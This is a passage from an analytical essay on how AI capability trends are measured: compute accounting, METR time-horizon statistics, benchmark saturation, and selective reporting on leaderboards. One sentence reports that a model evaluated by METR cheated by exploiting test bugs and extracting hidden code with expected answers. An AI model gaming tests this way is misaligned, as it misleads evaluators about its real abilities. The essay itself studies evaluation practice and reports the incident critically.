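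Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern using compute itself. Three principal components accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores on the same six benchmarks, but only the first clearly rose with compute. Both studies rely heavily on the same leaderboard, so they don't independently confirm the pattern.

### What to count as training compute

The formula $6ND$ worked well as a summary when nearly all compute went into text prediction, but it now leaves out a lot. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, the stage after text prediction, which includes reinforcement learning. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques could match a model's performance with a tenth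 of its pre-training compute.

Adding the two kinds of training compute doesn't solve the problem, because an operation in one stage may improve a model much more than an operation in the other. The total also leaves out inference compute, which a model uses while answering. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates from OpenAI's results that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main analysis because they had no data on inference compute.

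It is also unclear whose compute to count. If a large model generates the training text for a small one, the small model looks very efficient unless we add part of the large model's training compute to its total. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did. They list better data and "teacher" models among the possible sources of such advantages, so some of the apparent efficiency may be uncounted compute.

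Training compute has to be estimated when developers don't disclose it, and Epoch AI gives only a 90% range when they reveal too little. Errors in these estimates hardly matter on a chart that spans many orders of magnitude, but they matter more after adjusting for date. Suppose recorded compute typically varies by a factor of ten and the estimates are typically off by a factor of two. The errors then make up about 9% of the variance in log compute. If the correlation between compute and date is 0.85, the errors make up a third of the variance that remains after adjusting for date.

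### Comparisons that carry more weight

Comparing models within one family removes many of the differences between developers and years. Ho and colleagues did this for three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. Ten times as much compute added about 0.41 units of latent ability in the first generation, 0.46 in the second and 0.28 in LLaMA 3.1. Ability therefore still rises with compute within a family, but the slope varies. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by a factor of 4, 5 or 20 a year, depending on which slope they used.

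Controlled training runs give stronger evidence because researchers can change compute while keeping the data and method the same, or change the data while keeping compute the same. If a test measures programming, replacing some of the ordinary training text with computer code, without changing compute, should raise its scores, and raise them more than scores on a history test. If scores depended only on compute, neither test's scores would change.

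The leaderboard data contain a rough version of this comparison. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, being labeled an instruction or chat model was associated with an increase of 1.82 in the IFEval factor and a decrease of 1.03 in the MuSR factor. Model size had almost no effect on either. This pattern is better evidence that IFEval measures something about following instructions than any correlation with compute, though the developers who chose this kind of training may differ in other ways.

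Scores on different tests should also scale differently, for reasons that researchers can state in advance. A model has to store facts in its parameters, so model size should affect scores on a knowledge test more than scores on a test of methods that a small model can learn. The MMLU-Pro and mathematics results fit this expectation. They would be stronger evidence if someone had published the expected gap before collecting the scores.

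An easy safeguard is to run the same correlation on a number that clearly doesn't measure the capability, such as the probability a model gives to plausible wrong answers. If that number correlates with compute as strongly as the benchmark score does, the correlation gives no reason to prefer the benchmark score as a measure of the capability.

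## Checking the exponential growth of time horizons

METR's time horizons measure AI capability by the time skilled people need for the same tasks, which provides a unit that a correlation with training compute can't. On this measure, the best AI systems have improved exponentially since 2019, and that finding has held up in most of the checks that METR and its critics have run. Whether it means that capability itself has grown exponentially depends on how human time relates to difficulty.

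### From timed tasks to a doubling time

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and enlarged the task set in January 2026. The 228 tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are grouped into 79 families of similar problems. They take people from one second to about 30 hours. To find a task's length, METR usually pays several professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For example, times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes give a length of 60 minutes. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's value instead.

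Each AI system then attempts each task about six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. A system's attempts at the same task mostly have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of these sets of attempts were unanimous, compared with the roughly 60% that the fitted success rates would produce if attempts were independent. METR found that, among tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. A 50% success rate therefore reflects how many tasks a system can do more than its luck on any one of them.

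METR fits a logistic curve to each system's results separately. If $t$ is a task's length in human time, the chance of success is

$$P = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For the 80% horizon we need $(t/h)^{\beta} = 1/4$, so

$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

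With a 50% horizon of 720 minutes and a slope of 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is $720 \times 0.25^{1.67}$, or about 71 minutes. With a slope of 1 it would be 180 minutes. The first of these curves makes the following predictions:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 71 minutes | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

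The last row is an extrapolation, since no task in the set takes longer than 30 hours.

Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading systems against their release dates $d$ and fits a straight line to their logarithms:

$$\log_2 h = a + \frac{d}{\tau}.$$

The constant $\tau$ is the doubling time, which the 2025 paper put at about seven months. When METR repeated the estimate with the larger task set in January 2026, the doubling time since 2019 was again 196 days, though the points fit a straight line slightly less closely. The November 2026 update shows a faster recent rate. Horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on a report in The Information. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

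The newest horizons have always been the least certain, because the best systems keep reaching the longest tasks in the set. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered most that year. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. In May 2026, METR added its warning about values above 16 hours, along with a horizon estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A month later, GPT-5.6 Sol caused another problem by exploiting bugs in the tests and, in one case, extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) reports in *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* that the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such cheating.

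### Several curves through the same points

METR's method assumes that a model's success rate follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of the time tasks take humans, but it doesn't assume that time horizons grow exponentially. The fit doesn't use release dates, so the horizons could have grown by the same number of minutes each year, or stopped growing.

The exponential trend has also done fairly well as a forecast. In January 2026 the longest horizon was Claude Opus 4.5's, at about five hours. Cotra (2026) calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's own median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. At METR's faster doubling time of 131 days, five hours would grow to about 35 hours in a year. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week, presumably around 40 hours,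 is close to that and about twice what the older trend implied. The comparison is rough because the November tasks are different, but it suggests that horizons kept growing exponentially, at a faster rate than the long-run trend predicted.

Other growth patterns also fit the data, however. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated the systems' abilities and their growth over time in one statistical model, using four different shapes for the growth. This table gives the average date at which each shape reaches horizons of one month and 125 years. The 125-year threshold comes from one forecast of when AI will automate coding.

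| Growth in ability | Growth in horizons | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | Faster than exponential | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | Faster than exponential | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

All four shapes fitted the data about equally well. Moss had used only systems measured on the newer task set, and Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's 2025 paper, replied that the straight line or a power law close to it would probably fit best with results going back to 2019. When Moss added the older systems, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, although the longer record had a visible bend that none of the smooth curves fitted well.

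METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off because growth in time horizons hasn't slowed. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to forecast a ceiling from these data, but it isn't evidence that there is none. The chart supports only the claim that growth has been roughly exponential so far.

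### How far the horizons can move

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, tested how much the horizons depend on modelling choices. An error in METR's software prompted the test. The software had been penalizing steep slopes, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

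In one test, Barry took Opus 4.6's record and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

The shape of the logistic curve explains this. A steep curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there count heavily against it, and a shallower curve fits better. But a shallow curve also falls slowly at the other end, where there are few tasks to hold it in place. Suppose a system solves 60% of six-hour tasks, which makes its odds of success 1.5. A curve through that point has a 50% horizon of

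$$h = 6 \times 1.5^{1/\beta} \text{ hours}.$$

This gives 11.8 hours with a slope of 0.6 and 9 hours with a slope of 1. So failures on tasks that take people a few minutes can add hours to a frontier system's horizon.

Barry also tried eleven alternative ways of relating success to task length. For recent systems, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A logistic curve with the same slope for every system best predicted results on held-out task families, and it puts Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours. The choice of tasks matters more than the choice of method. Resampling the tasks often moves a horizon by a factor of two in either direction, and for Opus 4.6 the 95% range was 5.3 to 66 hours.

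Noise in the task lengths adds further uncertainty. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. The tasks that appear longest are probably shorter than they appear, because tasks with large upward errors tend to end up in that group. Barry added more noise to the lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizons with no noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is shaky, and Barry couldn't rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

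The doubling time is much steadier. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the horizon grew from four minutes to 12 hours, doubling 7.5 times in about 35 months, or once every 4.7 months. With the noise-adjusted 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6, it doubled 6.8 times, or once every 5.1 months. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. For example, if METR had timed people who work twice as fast, every horizon would be half as long, and the line on the logarithmic chart would move down without changing slope. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, with little effect on the doubling time.

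An error that grows with task length could distort the trend more. Suppose METR's task lengths are correct for the shortest tasks but double the true length for the longest. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), a note for METR, Kwa argues that such an error hardly matters over the whole trend, because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. That is about 13 doublings, and the error would remove only one. But if the whole error arose within the last three doublings, there would really have been only two, and the recent doubling time would be 50% longer than estimated.

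This is a serious possibility, because METR has few human timings for the longest tasks, where they matter most. In a comment on Moss's analysis, a statistician who works with METR said that about five of the 30 longest tasks have human timings. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that METR could therefore be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises a related worry that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, though no one can yet test this with METR's data. If so, METR has underestimated how long those tasks would take a typical professional, and the true growth is faster than the chart shows.

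### The dispute over 80% horizons

Someone deciding whether to delegate work may care more about the 80% horizon, which is less certain. Moss argued that METR's figures for it were about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of solving an hour-long task of average difficulty. If half of all hour-long tasks are easier than that by 3 units of log-odds and half are harder by the same amount, the system has a 99% chance on the easier tasks and a 17% chance on the harder ones, so it solves only 58% overall. METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss estimated that it was 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and less than one minute for a randomly chosen task.

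METR's side replied that its curve already reflects the spread in difficulty, because METR fits it to all tasks of each length, including the hard ones, and the spread makes the slope shallower. Moss accepted that it was wrong to describe METR's figure as the horizon for an average task. The statistician working with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons for recent systems that were about twice METR's. The statistician suggested that Moss's were so low because Moss had treated errors in experts' estimates as real differences in difficulty. Competent analysts can therefore disagree about these horizons by a factor of more than ten. Moss notes that this hardly affects forecasts, since changing every horizon by the same factor shifts the dates by about a year.

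Time horizons at even higher success rates can't be measured yet. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no system could score above 98%, and every system's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

### Minutes and difficulty

METR's curve assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve $f$, which has the same shape for every system:

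$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the system's ability, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI. This analysis found that difficulty is almost flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. To check that the flat stretch wasn't an artifact of the fit, they repeatedly estimated the curve on four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the remaining fifth. Both versions of their model did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy they tried. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. A rise in horizon from 4 to 15 minutes looks large on METR's chart, but it came with only small gains in success on tasks of any length.

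Another of their results shows why METR's chart still looks so regular. They took each system's ability $\alpha$, estimated from all the tasks together, and turned it into minutes with the simplest possible formula:

$$h \approx 2^{\,u+v\alpha}.$$

With the best-fitting constants $u$ and $v$, the formula gave horizons almost identical to METR's ($R^2 = 0.996$). These were closer to METR's figures than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons were, which allow for the flat stretch. METR's method may therefore be estimating a general ability on these tasks and expressing it in minutes. Taking logarithms gives $\log_2 h \approx u + v\alpha$, so exponential growth in the horizons and steady growth in this ability describe the same results.

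The exponential shape may even come from people and not from AI. Suppose that the time a person needs grows exponentially with a task's difficulty $b$ and shrinks exponentially with the person's skill $s$:

$$t = c\,e^{k(b-s)}.$$

An AI system of ability $a$ has an even chance on tasks of difficulty $b = a$, so its horizon is

$$h = c\,e^{k(a-s)}.$$

If the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, then AI ability that rises by the same amount every year produces an exponentially growing horizon. This assumption about human times is plausible. A programmer can correct a misspelled name in ten seconds and may need more than a day to trace an intermittent fault in a large program, but few people would call the second task ten thousand times as difficult. The assumption also fits Barry's finding that different people's times for the same task vary roughly multiplicatively,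 as they would if skill were normally distributed.

The raw number of tasks solved leads to the same conclusion. The range from one second to 30 hours spans almost 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over these doublings, a system would solve about 6% more of the set each time its horizon doubled. The same results would then form a straight line when plotted as the percentage of tasks solved, and an exponential when converted into human minutes.

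The time horizon rose from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that increase would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which is hard to accept.

Despite all this, the chart can still be right about minutes. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so minutes are a sensible unit for someone who wants to know how much paid work a system might take over. But Kwa warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. A system that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take longer to fix. The logarithm of minutes isn't a true scale of capability either, since the flat stretch shows that equal steps on it can be very unequal steps in difficulty. Thomson also had to choose between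 a quantity and its logarithm, but he had a theory of heat to guide him.

Nguyen and Fithian also warn that nobody knows how difficulty changes with task length beyond the range of the older tasks. If the curve is flat again between a day and a week, a system could pass through that range with little real improvement. The curve could also be steep there, and the same doubling of the time horizon would then represent a large advance. METR's straight-line fit wouldn't distinguish between these cases.

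### Tasks where human time predicts little

A time horizon is informative only if AI systems do worse on tasks that take people longer. Suppose a system solves 52% of one-minute tasks and 48% of ten-hour tasks, and its success rate falls evenly in between on a logarithmic scale of task length. Its 50% horizon is about 25 minutes. If it improves by two percentage points on every task, its horizon rises to ten hours.

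For METR's software tasks, the time humans need predicts AI success well overall, and Nguyen and Fithian found this relationship weak only in the flat stretch. METR found similar exponential trends in several other domains, including visual computer use, where horizons were much shorter. The method still works with shorter horizons as long as AI success falls as tasks get longer. But for questions about videos, METR found little correlation between human time and AI success, and concluded that the time horizon was not a sound measure there.

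Paid work provides two more cases. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with known prices, which should be a reasonable stand-in for the hours each job takes. OpenAI found that price didn't correlate with a model's success rate, and Kwa admits to not knowing why. Nguyen and Fithian also cite *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, which used thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on labour-market tasks. Human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of them. AI could still be improving quickly at such work, but a time horizon wouldn't be a good way to measure that improvement.

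METR's November 2026 update added tasks that require more judgment. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolated horizons are not METR's own measurements, and a constant ratio would not affect the growth rate. More importantly, Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation did. Four months is a short period, but if the difference lasts, the exponential rate on benchmark tasks won't apply to real research.

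Supporters of the chart point to trends on other benchmarks. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* argues that the case for exponential growth also rests on six years of earlier data and replications on other datasets, not only on a handful of long tasks. A critic of METR replied in a discussion on the news site Transformer that these replications have the same weaknesses: many use guessed task lengths, their tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train hard for all of them. Agreement between such benchmarks is weaker evidence than agreement between thermometers filled with different gases, where experimenters had reason to expect different errors.

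### METR's defence of the trend

Kwa concedes most of the criticisms of individual horizons and admits having no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. But Kwa defends the rate of growth on software and research tasks. Whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds makes little difference to a line that covers several orders of magnitude. Kwa considers the most important results of the 2025 paper to be the doubling time of six to seven months and the date when the trend would reach one month of work (167 hours), which the paper put at 2030.

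The sensitivity analyses support Kwa's growth rate, though they did not test the effect of errors in the longest tasks. Kwa's predicted date for a 167-hour horizon now looks less accurate. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, two more doublings would bring it to about 167. Systems would reach that level around the end of 2027 at the old rate of one doubling every 196 days, or in the middle of that year at the recent rate.

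METR may not keep measuring in human hours, because timing people on tasks that last weeks is expensive and few jobs of that length are self-contained enough to serve as tests. A comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* describes possible replacements, such as training AI judges to estimate how long tasks would take, or using data from ordinary work. Many of the new measures wouldn't be in human hours, so their trends might not be exponential even if AI kept improving at the same pace.

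## Looking for selection, reporting and optimization effects

Every point on a capability chart depends on people's choices. Benchmark designers choose the tasks, evaluators choose which models to run, and developers choose which results to publish and what to train for. Any of these choices can smooth out an uneven trend, and some can produce a rising line even when AI isn't improving.

### Benchmarks built for next year's models

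In the METR note on the limits of time horizons, Kwa writes that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one to two years. This is sensible because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models score 0.1% to 10% at launch, and describes a benchmark as already dead if the top model scores 80% at that point.

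Old tests then drop out. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped using it 18 months later, as it explained in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026). METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, and the new set was nearly saturated too by the time of METR's February progress report.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language benchmarks and found that 29 were saturated, with saturation more common among the older ones. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models score near the highest level yet reached and are too close together to tell apart. The count depends on how they estimate noise, because they treat a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. If the first and fifth models score 92% and 90% on such a test, the gap is about five standard errors by the usual formula but about half a standard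 error by theirs. When they used the full number of questions, more than 80% of the benchmarks moved to a different category of saturation, although their order changed little.

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a field that creates and solves new benchmarks "with clockwork regularity". That regularity can itself produce a straight trend line. Suppose designers release a benchmark every six months, and the best available model scores 5% on each one at release, then 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 100% at six-month intervals.

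| Month | Scores, oldest benchmark first | Total | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | |
| 6 | 20, 5 | 25 | 20 |
| 12 | 50, 20, 5 | 75 | 50 |
| 18 | 80, 50, 20, 5 | 155 | 80 |
| 24 | 95, 80, 50, 20, 5 | 250 | 95 |
| 30 | 100, 95, 80, 50, 20, 5 | 350 | 100 |
| 36 | 100, 100, 95, 80, 50, 20, 5 | 450 | 100 |

If $S(j)$ is the score $j$ half-years after release, the total after $n$ half-years and its latest increase are

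$$T(n) = \sum_{j=0}^{n} S(j), \qquad T(n) - T(n-1) = S(n).$$

Once the oldest benchmark reaches 100%, the total rises by 100 points every six months for as long as the releases continue. The total therefore follows a straight line even though each benchmark follows an S-curve.

If AI progress slows to half its former speed, designers who aim one to two years ahead will halve the increase in difficulty from one benchmark to the next. Scores on each benchmark will still take 30 months to go from 5% to 100%, so the total will keep rising at the same rate. The line will bend only when models reach 100% on a benchmark much sooner or later than its designers expected.

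Unlike a simple total, the ECI can detect that new tests are only slightly harder, provided the benchmarks' curves share a common shape.

Time horizons are also safer, because they are measured in human minutes and adding tasks doesn't automatically raise the line. But the choice of tasks can still change the line's slope. Suppose half of all one-hour jobs are self-contained enough to make good test tasks, but only a tenth of 100-hour jobs are, and AI systems fail at all the rest. A system with a one-hour horizon on the test tasks would succeed at 25% of all one-hour jobs, while a system with a 100-hour horizon would succeed at only 5% of all 100-hour jobs. Kwa acknowledges that METR's tasks are all self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration.

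### Charts that show only the record-holders

Many charts of AI progress show only the best result to date. Poleg's *The Task Horizon*, for example, plots the running maximum of METR's estimates for 26 models. A running maximum cannot fall, and it tends to rise just because there are more models.

Imagine no progress at all. Every model, old or new, gets a score drawn at random from the same normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that one model scores below $x$, the chance that $n$ models all do is $\Phi(x)^n$. The expected best score is therefore

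$$E[M_n] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,n\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\varphi(x)\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve itself.

| Models released so far | Expected record | Expected average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 |

If the number of models grows tenfold every two years, the record score rises by 1.7 standard deviations in four years. A straight line fits the three records with an $R^2$ of 0.99, even though the typical model has stayed the same.

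This effect is too small to explain METR's trend. METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so the standard deviation is about half a doubling. If all 26 models were equally capable, the luckiest would score about two standard deviations too high, or one doubling. The horizon doubled about 7.5 times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. One spurious doubling could still distort an estimate based on the latest year, particularly since the newest measurements have the widest error bars.

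Some of the variation between models is more than luck. If some models really are better, the record-holder is the right one to look at to find out what the best available AI can do. Even then, the record score may be rising because developers are making more attempts, not because their methods are improving. Retesting the record-holder on new tasks can separate luck from a real lead, since a lucky model will probably do worse the second time.

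METR's chart also omits some models, and METR asks readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable ones. In May 2026 it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR gives priority to models whose results bear on the risks of autonomous AI, and sometimes tests others out of curiosity. Its policy is to publish an estimate for any public model once it is confident in the estimate. This keeps METR from publishing only impressive results, but models that are hard to measure may still be missing.

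### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

The site converts these strengths into points, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

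Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model before publishing a score for one of them. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Meta's total rises to 43 with the Arena's separate vision leaderboard included. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

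Publishing only the best of several scores raises the expected result because the highest score tends to rise with the number of attempts, as records do. The size of the boost is in dispute. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but in another they report about 50 points from testing 20. These gains would require standard deviations between versions of about 65 and 27 points, respectively.

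LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation's spread was an arbitrary choice. It estimates the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as people cast new votes.

In a real test, Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly replied that the error ranges overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a developer who can keep the higher of two noisy scores still gains from that noise. The error ranges of roughly 21 points either way imply a standard deviation of about 11, so the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would start out about 20 points too high.

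Fresh votes remove that kind of luck but not real differences between versions. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. If that gap is real, it will persist as new votes come in. LMArena considers it a good thing that private testing helps developers find their best models, but "best" here means most liked by the site's voters, not necessarily most capable.

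LMArena initially defended itself by saying that it publishes scores only for models that developers release. The blogger Simon Willison found this disappointing, because a developer can still test dozens of versions and use the scores to choose which one to release. LMArena has since promised that if a developer tested more than 10 models in parallel, it will mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes come in. The new votes correct for versions that scored well by luck, but developers can still select the version that best suits voters' tastes.

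If every developer had always tested 27 versions privately, their scores would all be too high by a similar amount and the trend would keep its slope. The trend becomes too steep when newer models are picked from more privately tested versions than older ones were.

The mix of prompts also changes. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had, with no announcement, almost stopped receiving votes, so the ratings of many old models are based on an older mix of prompts. In a simulation with four models, retiring one of them before the mix changed altered the final ranking.

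### Choosing the benchmarks, tools and attempts

Developers can choose from many benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 in 61 reports by major developers. Suppose a new model is exactly as capable as its predecessor, and chance differences between their scores have a standard deviation of 2 points on each of 40 benchmarks. If the developer publishes only the 10 most favourable comparisons, the new model will appear to lead by about 2.5 points. If the developer did this with every release, it could report steady progress even though the average across all 40 benchmarks had barely changed.

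The number of attempts also affects the score if a test counts a problem as solved when any attempt succeeds. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on each independent attempt, its expected scores with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 attempts are 20%, 36%, 59%, 83% and 97%. A developer who doubled the attempts with every release would therefore get an S-curve even if the model never changed. The gain would be smaller on tasks like METR's, because a system's attempts at the same task mostly have the same result.

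Developers often disclose very little about the prompts, tools and sampling behind their published scores. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models in one week of September 2026. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, points out that, judging by the published results alone, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 would be the best model for programming agents, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Marie doubts this conclusion because of the missing details.

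METR takes more care to avoid tuning its setup to the test tasks. It chooses each model's tools on a small set of development tasks, then runs the model on a separate test set. It also checks whether the model had enough tokens to work with. But newer models may still get better tools, so the trend describes models and tools together.

### Training on the test task

Developers can raise a model's score on a test by training it on similar tasks, even if none of the test's questions leak into the training data. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this training on the test task, and they don't regard it as cheating. Examples include adding question-and-answer data to the training text and choosing the mix of text by its effect on benchmark scores.

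They tested 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, comparing those trained before and after November 2023, when developers were beginning to report such practices. Their equation was

$$A = \alpha\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r,$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is training compute, $c_e$ is the point at which scores begin to rise and $r$ is the score from guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

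Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' remaining advantage on both benchmarks was small and statistically insignificant.

To check this explanation, they gave the extra training to copies of older models. The copies gained an advantage over the originals much like that of the newer models. When the copies and the originals then both received further training of the same kind, the advantage disappeared again.

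Much of the newer models' advantage on MMLU came from the question format. The usual version lists four options and asks for a letter. The *cloze* version doesn't list the options, and the software compares the probabilities that the model gives to each full answer. Newer models had no significant lead on MMLU in cloze form. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, which normally use cloze, they had no lead until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's format. Simply memorizing MMLU questions wouldn't have given newer models a lead on the rewritten benchmarks.

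Equal preparation changed the trends as well as the comparisons:

| Measurement | Before equal preparation | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of older models' MMLU scores to a straight line in log compute ($R^2$) | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Compute at which older models' MMLU scores begin to rise | $10^{22}$ | $6 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Gain in the best scores for a given compute since November 2023 | 1 | about 1/6 |

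The first two rows show results after the older models had been trained on 64,000 examples. The last row compares areas between curves, with the original gain set to 1. Model rankings also shifted, by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and by as many as 21.

The first row matters most for what we can infer from smooth trends. Training on the test task made an irregular trend smooth, with the same models, pre-training and questions. A smooth curve therefore isn't evidence that developers have avoided training for the test, and may mean that they have all done a lot of it.

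Whether the extra training distorts the measurement depends on what the test is for. Someone who learns to answer with the letter B instead of a full sentence hasn't learned any more history, so the 7 points on MMLU mostly don't reflect knowledge. The 19 points on GSM8K are harder to dismiss, because people get better at school mathematics by practising it, and a model that has already practised can do problems that an unprepared model can't. Comparing models after equal preparation therefore measures how well they do after practice, rather than what they can do today.

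Singh and colleagues varied the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's final training to test how much preparing for the Arena helps. They compared the model with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, in which another AI model judges answers to 500 difficult prompts from the site. With shares of 0%, 30% and 70%, the model won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons. Its MMLU scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the gain didn't extend to exam questions. LMArena objects that this fixed set of prompts, with no human votes, doesn't represent the live site. But 7.3% of the live site's prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month.

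### Leaked questions

*Contamination* means that a test's own questions or answers have reached the model in training. Suppose a model can solve a share $s$ of the questions honestly and has memorized the answers to a random share $c$. Its score is then

$$S = c + (1-c)s = s + c(1-s).$$

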